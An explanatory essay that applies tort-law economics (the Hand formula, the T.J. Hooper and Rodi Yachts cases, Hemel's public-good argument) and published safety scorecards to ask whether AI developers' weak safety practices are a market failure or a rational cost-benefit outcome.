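# Weak safety practices across AI developers: market failure or cost-benefit outcome?

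## What would make weak safety practices a market failure?

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sell access to them. They decide for themselves how much to spend on keeping those systems from doing harm, within the limits of a body of law that is still new. A safety practice is anything a developer does to prevent that harm, such as testing a model before release, building safeguards against misuse, guarding the model against theft, submitting to audits, disclosing problems, or delaying a launch. Developers have many of these practices in common, and outside reviewers call many of them weak.

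Economics offers two explanations for weak safety practices. One is a market failure, in which developers do not bear the full harm they may cause, buyers cannot judge safety, or competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. The other is that stronger precautions would cost more than they are worth, so developers already take roughly the right level of precaution. Both explanations treat developers as rational, but only the first implies that people in general would be better off if developers did more.

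### Two tests for one precaution

A firm deciding on a precaution can compare its cost with the loss it would save the firm itself, meaning the damages it would otherwise pay and the customers it would otherwise lose. This is the private cost-benefit test. The social cost-benefit test is the same comparison with everyone's costs and benefits included. The UK government, in *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending and regulation, tells officials to look past their own organisation to society as a whole. (The society in question is the United Kingdom's. AI systems cross borders, so a national version of the test can leave out much of the harm.)

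Neither test requires zero risk. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2002) gives the example of an accident that would cause losses of 100. Its probability is 15% if the firm takes no care, 10% with moderate care and 8% with high care. The social goal is to minimise the cost of care plus the expected losses (the losses multiplied by their probability). The first four columns below contain Shavell's figures, and the last gives the cost of the same choices to a firm that bears only half the losses.

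| Care | Cost of care | Expected losses | Total cost to society | Total cost to a firm bearing half the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society because moving up to it costs 3 and reduces expected loss by 5, while moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces expected loss by only 2 more. A reviewer who shows that a developer could be safer therefore still has to show that the added safety is worth its cost.

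A firm that pays for all the losses faces society's costs and chooses moderate care. A firm that pays for none of them takes no care, because care would only add to its expenses. A firm that pays for half also takes no care, because on these numbers its share must exceed 60% before moderate care saves it more than it costs. Making a firm partly responsible for losses can therefore leave its level of care unchanged, at least where precautions come in large steps.

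Courts have their own version of the social test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the American judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving its barge unattended before it broke loose and sank. Hand made the owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this rule, known as the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent when B is less than P times L. Since L includes losses to other people, a judge who applies the formula holds the firm to something close to the social test, however small the firm's own stake.

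The formula should weigh a precaution's cost against only the expected loss it would remove. In Shavell's example, high care costs an extra 3 and reduces the expected loss by 2, so a judge who compared the 3 with the whole remaining expected loss of 10 would be wrong to demand it. The formula tests how carefully a firm acts, and courts seldom extend it to how much of the activity the firm engages in. As Shavell points out, a careful firm is not liable under a negligence rule for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how much to do. A developer could in principle meet every standard of care while releasing a product whose remaining risk outweighs its value.

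### The same behaviour from two causes

Suppose a developer is considering two more months of testing before a release. The testing would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident costing $10 billion, which is $100 million of expected harm. The developer would bear $10 million of that through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the remaining $90 million.

If the testing costs $20 million and saves the firm only $10 million, the firm rationally skips it. Society then loses a $100 million benefit that would have cost $20 million, and ends up $80 million worse off. If the testing costs $150 million, the firm also skips it, but that decision is right for society too, because the testing would cost more than the harm it prevents. Testing is worthwhile for both the firm and society if it costs less than $10 million, and for neither if it costs more than $100 million.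 Between those figures, it is worthwhile for society but not for the firm.

In both cases, an observer sees a firm decline a precaution that would have prevented harm. If its rivals have similar costs and bear a similar share of the harm, they decline it too, and the whole industry looks lax. The observer can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the precaution would have cost $20 million or $150 million.

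A market failure is a situation in which firms acting rationally produce an outcome worse for society than another feasible one. The firm in the $20 million case makes no mistake, yet the case is a market failure. Showing that developers weigh costs and benefits therefore does not rebut a charge of market failure. The dispute is over whether the private and social tests give the same result. The results may match for one precaution and differ for another, so one industry can contain both cases.

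The example simplifies by counting only the firm's $20 million as the cost to society. The delay also deprives users of the product for two months. If using it during that time is worth $90 million to them beyond what they would pay for it, the social cost of testing is $110 million, and skipping the testing is right after all.

Rivalry has the opposite effect. Suppose $15 million of the $20 million is profit on sales that would go to a faster competitor. The competitor gains what the firm loses, so the cost to society is only the remaining $5 million. If every competitor adopts the same testing, none loses sales to another, and each firm pays $5 million to save itself $10 million. The firms would then all take a precaution together that none would take alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, call this a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible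 AI Development*. More recent race models build on the same concern, including one covered in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

### Where the other $90 million goes

Most arguments for a market failure in AI rest on externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in the price. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) use a textbook definition, in which the effect must be "direct, unintentional, and uncompensated". Their standard example is a factory whose smoke drifts over the people downwind.

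The definition of an externality excludes risks that somebody knowingly accepts in a private deal, as when a worker takes a dangerous job for higher pay or a business buys a coding agent at a discount, knowing that it sometimes deletes files. If a fraudster uses that agent to steal a stranger's savings, the loss is an externality because the stranger never agreed to the risk. The stranger is a third party, a person who may be harmed by an AI system but has no contract with its developer or deployer.

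EPA also excludes losses that occur only through changes in prices. Askell and colleagues discuss workers displaced by automation as a negative externality, but under EPA's definition, a worker whose wage falls because a machine does the job more cheaply has suffered a real loss without any market failure. Estimates of the size of AI's externalities will therefore differ depending on whether they count such losses.

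Even a true externality can disappear if the parties bargain. The EPA, following the economist Ronald Coase, gives the example of a farm whose pesticide pollutes its neighbours' wells. If property rights are clear, the damage is known and bargaining is easy, the farm and its neighbours can agree on the efficient amount of pesticide without government involvement. This works best when only a few people are involved. A bank negotiating a large contract with an AI developer can buy two months of testing, but the future victims of an AI-assisted fraud do not know they will be victims and cannot pool their money to buy it.

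Harm to customers is a less clear case of market failure than harm to strangers. Customers who know how risky a product is pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller bears the expected harm through a lower price. Askell and colleagues accept the standard result that firms invest the socially optimal amount in product safety when markets function well and information is perfect, but they doubt that buyers have enough information. Most buyers of a complex machine-learning model can no more evaluate its safety than a passenger can evaluate aviation software. When sellers know more than buyers about a product's safety, which economists call an information asymmetry, the firm no longer bears the expected harm through the price.

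One objection is that a catastrophe that would ruin or kill the people who run an AI company is hardly external to them. Askell and colleagues partly agree, noting that firms will not treat a disaster as external if it also hits them or their customers, though they may still give it too little weight. The 60% threshold in Shavell's example suggests why, since a developer can bear some of the harm without bearing a large enough share to take adequate care.

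Developers may also misjudge the risk. Askell and colleagues observe that even people who understand the technical details may find an AI system's safety extremely hard to measure, and that an overconfident company will spend too little on safety. Such errors could lead to weak practices even if private and social interests matched. The remedy would then be better knowledge of the risk, since a firm that believes an accident is nearly impossible will not respond much to having to pay more for causing one.

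### Who holds which view

The *International AI Safety Report*, a series of scientific assessments that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, contains the best-known statement of the market-failure view. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. They write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the socially optimal level of risk reduction, especially where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is an AI system that enables people to make non-consensual intimate images. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the cost of developing the product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this "a typical market failure".

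The person in the image is plainly a third party, so that example shows that some harm is external. But it doesn't show that the precautions developers omit would cost less than the harm they would prevent, which is the other condition in the $20 million case.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking". It argued instead from economic theory and from other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines on thin margins sometimes cut corners on safety procedures. It also gave the main counterargument, that companies releasing risky models could lose their users' trust and so have a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. Some later work is also theoretical. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents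 a model in which, for example, a liable AI provider may pass the cost on to the firms that build on its system by charging higher access fees.

Defenders of market outcomes argue that if many developers with different owners and strategies all stop at about the same level of care, and customers keep buying, then more care is probably not worth buying. This argument assumes that the people who would benefit from more care have some way to pay for it, which most of them lack in the $20 million case.

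The libertarian Cato Institute's *How Market Failure Arguments Lead to Misguided Policy* objects to measuring markets against an unattainable ideal and asks for comparisons with realistic alternatives. This is a good reason to keep the word "feasible" in the definition. Two months of testing is feasible if developers know how to do it at the stated price, but a government may not be able to get them to do it at that price. If the rules needed to secure the $20 million of testing cost another $90 million in paperwork and delay, society would pay $110 million to prevent $100 million of harm, and would be better off leaving the market failure alone. The EPA therefore does not consider an unaddressed externality enough to justify regulation without some evidence that intervention would improve welfare.

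### What each explanation predicts

Skipping a precaution looks the same under both explanations, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. The predictions below assume that other things are equal, and some are weaker tests than they look. For example, developers might welcome a joint rule because it keeps out smaller competitors, and informed buyers' choices show what safety is worth to them but may not reflect what it is worth to other people.

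| Evidence | If weak practices are a market failure | If stronger precautions are not worth their cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to customers and to third parties | Developers guard more against harms that customers notice and punish than against equally large harms to strangers | Care follows the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it, whoever the victim is |
| Joint and unilateral choices | Developers accept some precautions if rivals must take them too, and refuse them alone | Developers see no more value in the precaution when everyone takes it |
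| Response to changed rules | When developers must pay for more of the harm, they add precautions that cost less than the harm prevented | Making developers pay for the harm changes little, and mandates add more cost than benefit |
| Cost of omitted precautions | Some cost less than the total harm they would prevent | They cost more than the total harm they would prevent |
| Informed buyers | Where poor information is the cause, buyers who can judge safety demand and pay for more than the usual level | Buyers who can judge safety accept the usual level and decline to pay for more |

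## How weak are the practices AI developers share?

Claims that AI developers take too little care rest mostly on scorecards, in which outsiders list what a responsible developer would do and grade each company against that list. One of the broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies from the United States, China and Europe.

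### The AI Safety Index

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators, or specific practices and results, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its models. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own publications and the press. The rest came from a 35-question survey, which only five of the nine companies answered. The indicators were grouped into six domains. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score on the American college scale, where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0.

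A safety framework is a company's published policy on catastrophic risk. It sets out which dangers the company will test for, what results would worry it, and how it would respond. The existential safety domain covers plans and research for keeping control of future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
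|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
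| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

None of the nine developers scored above a C+. Existential safety was the weakest domain, with six Fs and no grade above a D+. The graders found no explicit safety strategy even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored higher than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

Some readers will think that planning for AI beyond human ability is too speculative to grade. The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so we can estimate it without that one. Anthropic would rise to about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI to about 2.4, a C+, while Google DeepMind would keep its C and Mistral its F. Including the contested domain therefore lowers the two leaders' grades by a notch each, and the rest of their shortfall comes from more ordinary matters such as testing and oversight.

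### Common precautions and rare ones

The leading developers commonly test models for dangerous abilities before release. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine experts in biology and two in chemistry test how much the model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 questions about 52 laboratory protocols and compared its answers with those of 12 scientists with doctorates. Google DeepMind and Meta published assessments of similar scope, and xAI published a less extensive one. The Future of Life Institute found no published assessment of biological or cyber risk for the models it graded from the other four companies.

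The same five companies have published safety frameworks, and they revised them as legal deadlines neared. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve such frameworks, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and some smaller developers. The frameworks resemble one another. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists among the features they share a timetable for testing and intentions to set up internal and external oversight and to update the policy from time to time.

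Independent checks on the testing are much rarer. The Future of Life Institute's graders concluded that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Outsiders test some models, but developers including OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their testers, and other companies say little about whether testers are free to publish. Anthropic promises outside reviews of its risk reports in its framework, yet one grader found "no independent audit". OpenAI also disclosed that some outside testing finished late, after its own staff had been using the model widely for a while.

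Another rare precaution is the human uplift trial, a controlled experiment in which some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it. Such a trial measures the added danger more directly than a quiz does. According to the institute, no company ran one for the flagship model it graded. (Its evidence sheets do list early results from an outside laboratory's uplift trial under Google DeepMind, in an entry that draws partly on a report about an earlier Gemini model.)

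Few frameworks contain numerical thresholds. In a framework, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to be dangerous enough. If the trigger is a word like "severe" or "acceptable", the company decides when the promise applies. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies less than 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. In individual tests, however, OpenAI compared some of GPT-5.5's biological skills with numerical limits it had chosen beforehand. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

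Hardly any company gives someone outside top management the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not determine whether any body at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without the executives' agreement. Its graders found no board power over deployment in Meta's framework and no defined decision-maker in xAI's. Stelling and colleagues looked for a senior executive responsible for risk and found something close to one only at Anthropic. Seven of the twelve companies they assessed scored zero on internal audit.

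The common precautions inform a company's managers but leave decisions to them. Measures that would constrain managers, such as an auditor, a numerical threshold or a veto, are less common. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also loosened earlier pledges to pause. This pattern fits a market failure, because constraints matter most when safety and profit conflict. But it also fits an innocent explanation that Stelling and colleagues raise, which is that managers want discretion because the science is unsettled and a rule written today may be wrong next year.

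### What other scorings add

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. They also calculated that a company matching the best performer on each criterion would score a little over half (the paper gives both 51% and 54%), about three times the median.

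That calculation bears on whether better practices are feasible, which the definition of a market failure requires. The composite includes only commitments that some developer has already made. In governance, it scores 75% against a median of 20%, so most companies leave out commitments that a competitor has made. In risk analysis, the composite scores below 40%, so developers have no good method to copy. When no one yet knows how to take a precaution, its absence is a research problem before it is a market failure. Even in governance, the composite doesn't prove that better practices are feasible for every company, because a commitment may cost one company more than another, and no company has shown that it can afford all of them together.

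Stelling and colleagues' ratings aren't a fully independent check on the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute took the index's framework indicators and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI. The institute's own panel did the grading, though, and some results differ. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while the panel graded Google DeepMind's framework higher. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

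Transparency is a separate measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one.

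The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers have since added new indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the decline is still real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Many of the 100 indicators, including energy use, are only loosely related to preventing harm.

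Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares what developers report about their models' abilities with what they report about safety. Nearly all developers publish results on the same tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. But on nine tests of safety, fairness and related qualities, most of the entries for seven leading models are blank, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two. Stanford HAI cautions that developers do run safety tests internally but don't publish the results in a comparable form. Those tests therefore do little to help customers choose the safer product.

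A few measurements cover how models behave. On a benchmark that Stanford HAI cites, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but all the models did worse when testers used prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. The usual precautions therefore seem to work tolerably in ordinary use but less well against people who intend harm, whose victims are often third parties.

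### What a low grade leaves open

Most of this evidence concerns documents. Only the current-harms domain of the AI Safety Index deals mainly with results, through benchmark scores and the record of serious incidents. xAI received an F in that domain after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it or see how much they spend on guarding their models against theft, and that it has trouble telling whether a company does little or just discloses little.

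These scores will be too low for a careful company with little on paper and too high for one that writes good rules but ignores them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share them. They also concede that their method gives a company credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too lenient.

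Incident counts are not yet much help in judging safety practices. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Stanford HAI notes that the database is skewed towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. The increase could reflect less care, wider use of AI or more attentive reporters, and nobody has adjusted the counts for the amount of use.

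None of the scorecards considers cost. The institute asked its graders to apply "absolute performance standards", the same for every company, and gave them no estimate of what any precaution would cost or how much harm it would prevent. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark". The grades therefore don't show whether a company's precautions are efficient, since a company could take every precaution that passes the social cost-benefit test and still get a C, and one with an A might have overspent to earn it. Precautions can also make a product worse, and the grades don't account for this. Stanford HAI reports that training a model to be safer can make it less accurate.

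Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the seven graders, wants proof that developers can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He says the companies have admitted the risk could be one in ten or higher. Both statements appear in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the previous edition.

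Whether such a target is worth its cost depends on how much risk a developer poses now. Suppose that losing control would cost $100 trillion. Halving a yearly risk of one in ten would then be worth $5 trillion a year, which would justify almost any precaution. Halving a risk of two in a hundred million would be worth $1 million a year, which might not pay for a small team of testers. Both steps bring a developer closer to Russell's target. If the risk is anywhere near what Russell says the companies have admitted, a great deal of extra care would pass the social test long before a developer got close to the target. That conclusion comes from the risk estimate, not from the grades.

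The index's low grades also can't count as independent evidence of a market failure, because the Future of Life Institute assumes something like one at the outset. Its two-page summary of the index begins from the premise that competition may reward profits over safety, and the institute publishes the grades to create reputational pressure in the other direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the graders are prominent researchers with serious worries about advanced AI. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing have little to do with how careful a company is. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, also an institute project, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

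Mistral, which came last, has a more specific complaint. Its models are open-weight, meaning that customers can download, alter and run them on their own machines. The company told Axios that customers can build in whatever controls their situation requires, and that open models let outsiders scrutinise what a handful of companies would otherwise decide in private. There is an economic case for leaving controls to customers. A hospital may know better than Mistral which safeguards a medical chatbot needs, and may be able to add them more cheaply. An indicator that measures whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards will inevitably count against a company that releases the whole model.

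The objection only partly explains an F in five of six domains. An open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities before release. It can also disclose information about its models. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release open models, averaged 81 on the transparency index, while Wan and colleagues placed Mistral in a bottom group that averaged 15. Customers who add safeguards do so for their own purposes, and a fraudster who downloads the model will remove any it has.

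### How far the companies differ

Scores range from 2.66 to 0.33, too wide a spread to speak of a single industry practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind form one group, each with a C+ for risk assessment. Meta is alone below them. Of the remaining five companies, four received an F for risk assessment and one received a D-.

Some of this spread may be efficient. Under the Hand formula, a less dangerous product requires less precaution, yet the graders held every company to the same standard. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026, so it may have had less to guard against. That explanation doesn't fit xAI well, because Grok 4.1 performed about as well as other leading models on cyber tests, according to the institute's evidence sheets.

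National rules account for more of it. Chinese law already requires labels on AI-generated content and security assessments before some AI services launch, and the institute warns that Chinese companies may have fewer voluntary policies partly because they deal with their regulators in other ways. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, but they may still take precautions. However, the Chinese rules don't explicitly cover the catastrophic risks that Western frameworks address.

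Some companies have safety frameworks and test for dangerous abilities while others don't, so at least one developer has found these precautions worth paying for. The others may face higher costs, sell less dangerous products, or bear less of the harm their products cause. But nearly every company goes without independent review of its safety tests, including the three that otherwise take the most care. Defenders of the market can point to this agreement among rivals as a sign that such reviews cost more than they are worth.

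## Does an industry-wide custom show that more safety is not worth its cost?

Long before AI systems existed, courts had to decide what an industry's custom proves. A custom is the level of precaution that most firms in an industry take, and a company accused of carelessness often replies that it followed the custom. If customs are usually efficient, a judge should give that reply some weight, and an outside reviewer should be slow to call a common practice weak. The best-known American case on the question concerns two tugboats without working radios.

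### Two tugs and a storm warning

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges of coal north. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. The government had broadcast weather forecasts the day before, and four other tugs that set out at the same time had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), concluded from the testimony of three of their captains that they had done so because of the radio reports. The *Hooper*'s radio was out of order, and the *Montrose* had a useless homemade set. No statute required a tug of this kind to carry a radio, so the court had to decide whether a careful owner would have supplied one.

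Coxe held that the owner should have, because radios had become almost universal on coastal tugs. On appeal in 1932, Learned Hand, who stated the Hand formula fifteen years later, reached the same result for a different reason. In the opinion, excerpted in Whitney's *Case brief*, Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. An adequate radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and gave the barges a great deal of protection.

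Hand didn't need that famous sentence to decide the case, because he found no custom either way. Some tugs had radios and others did not. Where some firms had thought a device necessary, he reasoned, a court could at least say "that they were right, and the others too slack".

Later scholars doubted even that account of the facts. Landes and Posner (1987), in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law*, and Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, reexamined the case record. According to Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, they concluded that at least 90% of tugs on the East Coast already had radios. If so, the tug industry, the standard example of a lagging industry, had not lagged in adopting radios.

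The same figure appears in Coxe's opinion as one captain's estimate, and Coxe adds that many of the radios belonged to the captains. Hand was counting radios that owners supplied, and found only one company that supplied them. Both could be right, since nearly every tug may have carried a radio while hardly any owner paid for one, because the people who would be aboard in a storm had bought their own.

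Whether a precaution is customary therefore depends on how one describes it, and this is also true in AI. Leading developers commonly test their models for dangerous abilities, which they can cite in their defence, but critics can point out that these developers rarely let an independent reviewer check the tests.

Hand's remark about slack firms applies more directly to precautions that only some developers take. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have published safety frameworks. By Hand's reasoning the other four are too slack, though that inference is somewhat hasty because the tugs all faced the same storm, while some AI models are more dangerous than others.

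### Why a worthwhile device should spread

Landes and Posner also objected to Hand's economics. In a passage that Hemel quotes, they wrote that if a safety device costs much less than it is worth to the customer, "it is impossible to understand why the device is not customary".

Suppose a cargo owner faces an expected loss of 10 on each voyage, and a radio costing 7 would reduce it to 1. A tug owner who installs the radio can charge 8 more for the tow. The cargo owner pays 8 to save 9, the tug owner spends 7 to earn 8, and tug owners without radios lose business until they install them too. If radios stay rare, the natural conclusion is that they don't save 9. Landes and Posner limit this argument to devices that cost much less than they save. A device that costs 7 and saves 7.5 might go uninstalled for years because nobody thinks the gain justifies renegotiating the contracts.

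The defence of AI developers' shared practices rests on this argument, which works only if the person at risk is a customer. Posner, by then a federal judge, stated that condition explicitly in *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated* (Posner, 1993). A barge had broken loose from a dock on a canal in the Chicago area and hit another dock and two boats, causing about $100,000 of damage. Nobody had inspected its ropes in almost five days.

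Posner called the rule that custom is no defence "obviously sound" where the victims have no dealings with the industry. Their losses cost the industry nothing unless a court makes it pay. But customers can leave or refuse to pay full price for a dangerous service, even if they have no right to sue. The market then sets a level of care that takes their preferences into account.

The case contained both situations. The owners of the damaged boats were strangers, so the usual precautions against runaway barges might have been too weak to protect them. But the barge company and the dock operator were also disputing which of them was to blame, and they were linked by contracts with the same customers. By custom, the barge company moored the barge with enough sound ropes and the dock operator inspected them afterwards. Posner took this to be the cheapest division of labour the market had found.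 The trial judge was to ask which firm had departed from it, without having to work out the costs and benefits of barge transport from scratch.

Posner trusted that custom partly because strangers could sue. Both firms could expect to pay for damage to strangers, so both wanted to prevent it cheaply. A custom can therefore also be good evidence about care towards strangers, if the firms that follow it expect to pay when strangers are hurt. How much AI developers can expect to pay depends on the limits of liability law.

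Posner's test also gives an odd result for the *Hooper*. The victims were all customers, because the barge company had hired the tugs and the coal owners had hired the barges. If tugs had customarily sailed without radios, the test would have favoured deferring to that custom, but Hand refused in this case to let an industry set its own standard.

### Customers and strangers in AI

Some harms from AI fall mainly on the buyer. A coding agent may delete its user's files, or a chatbot may give a law firm a false citation. The buyer notices, complains and can move to a competitor. The industry's customary level of care is most likely to be about right for harms like these, if buyers can judge what they are getting.

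The claim fails for a person who appears in a fake sexual image or loses savings to an AI-assisted fraud. AI is a harder case than the barges because the customer may be the wrongdoer. A cargo owner gained nothing if a barge hit somebody's boat, and at worst did not care. A fraudster choosing between two models prefers the one with weaker safeguards, so some customers push developers to take less care. By Posner's test, a widely shared level of protection against misuse is almost no evidence of whether more would be worth its cost.

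Some users fall between these because they are customers in name but can't do what Posner expects of customers. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, for example, was a wrongful-death suit over a minor's relationship with an AI companion, and a teenager is poorly placed to weigh that sort of risk. Users of a free service can stop using it, but they can't demand a lower price in return for accepting a danger.

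*Rodi Yachts* also bears on Mistral's argument that customers who download its models can add whatever controls they need. Leaving the safeguards to a customer such as a hospital may be efficient, just as leaving the inspections to the dock was. But the dock received a barge only about once a year and employed nobody who could inspect the ropes. Posner suggested that the dock might have prevented the accident by making a 20-cent phone call to tell the barge company this, since the company could then have added another rope. A division of labour protects people only if each side does its part or warns the other that it won't. A developer that releases an open-weight model often does not know who has downloaded it or what safeguards they have added.

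### The price of finding out

Landes and Posner assume that someone knows how much the device saves. Hemel, a law professor, drops that assumption and shows how an industry of rational firms could fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution, even when every victim is a customer.

In Hemel's example, a tug without a radio faces an expected loss of 10, and a radio costs 7. The radio will reduce the loss by either 9 or 1, and the owner thinks the two equally likely. On average it saves 5, less than its cost. The owner can pay 2 for a study that reveals the true figure. An owner who is responsible for all the losses has three options.

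| Choice | Study | Radio | Expected accident losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a radio without a study | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Study first, and install only if the radio saves 9 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 11 |

The owner does neither, which is the right decision for one tug. The study has an even chance of showing that a radio is worth installing, which would leave the owner 2 better off (a saving of 9 minus a cost of 7). The study is therefore worth 1 on average, but it costs 2.

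But the result is just as useful to every other owner, and sharing it adds no cost. Two owners who split the cost would break even, and three or more would gain. With 100 owners, the study is worth 100 in total and still costs 2, so the industry is making a mistake by going without it, even though no single owner is. The owners could form an association and pay 0.02 each. But if owners who don't join can learn the result anyway, each would rather let the others pay.

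A public good is something that nobody can keep others from using and that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Hemel argues that knowledge about precautions is a public good, and this answers Landes and Posner's puzzle. A valuable device may be missing because no firm has had enough reason to find out that it is valuable.

In Hemel's model, making owners liable for negligence does not solve the problem. An owner who neither studies the question nor installs a radio expects to lose half of any lawsuits, at an average cost of 5. Studying the question before deciding would cost 5.5, and installing a radio without a study would cost 7. The study becomes worth paying for only after an accident, when a cargo owner who has lost 1,000 will pay an expert 2 for an even chance of winning it back. The court's judgment then informs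 the whole industry. Hemel concedes that most such cases settle, that courts decide some of the others without considering the precaution, and that judges and juries make mistakes.

Ignorance can also lead an industry to take too much care, since further study might show that a customary precaution costs more than it saves. Hemel mentions a sweatshirt maker that defended itself by citing a commercial standard under which fabric was acceptable if flames took at least four seconds to spread. The point where further fireproofing stopped being worthwhile could as easily have been three or five seconds as four. Hemel's argument weakens the case for treating a custom as efficient, but it does not show whether the custom calls for too much care or too little.

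### Do rivals copy safety research?

Hemel allows that custom may be more trustworthy in an industry with only a few large firms. In the example, an owner with three tugs would pay for the study even if no other owner contributed. Similarly, a developer with a quarter of the AI market might capture about a quarter of the industry's gain from a safety finding, and would pay for research that cost less than that but not for research that cost more. But Hemel also notes that an industry with so few firms may not be competitive enough for its customs to reflect what customers want, and Landes and Posner's argument depends on competition.

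A company has less reason to study a precaution when much of the harm falls on strangers. Suppose a tug owner bore only half of the losses. A radio would then save that owner at most 4.5, so the owner would refuse to pay 7 for it whatever the study found, and the study would be worthless to the owner at any price. On Hemel's numbers, the study could change the decision only if the owner bore more than seven-ninths of the losses. So a large developer may have good reason to learn how to stop its coding agent from deleting files, but much less reason to learn how much a new safeguard would reduce fraud.

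In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea of a public good to AI safety as a whole. They argue that markets may supply too little of it, because a company pays for its own precautions while the benefits spread to everyone, including rivals that spent nothing. They draw on experience in areas such as climate change and global health, where countries also gain from one another's efforts.

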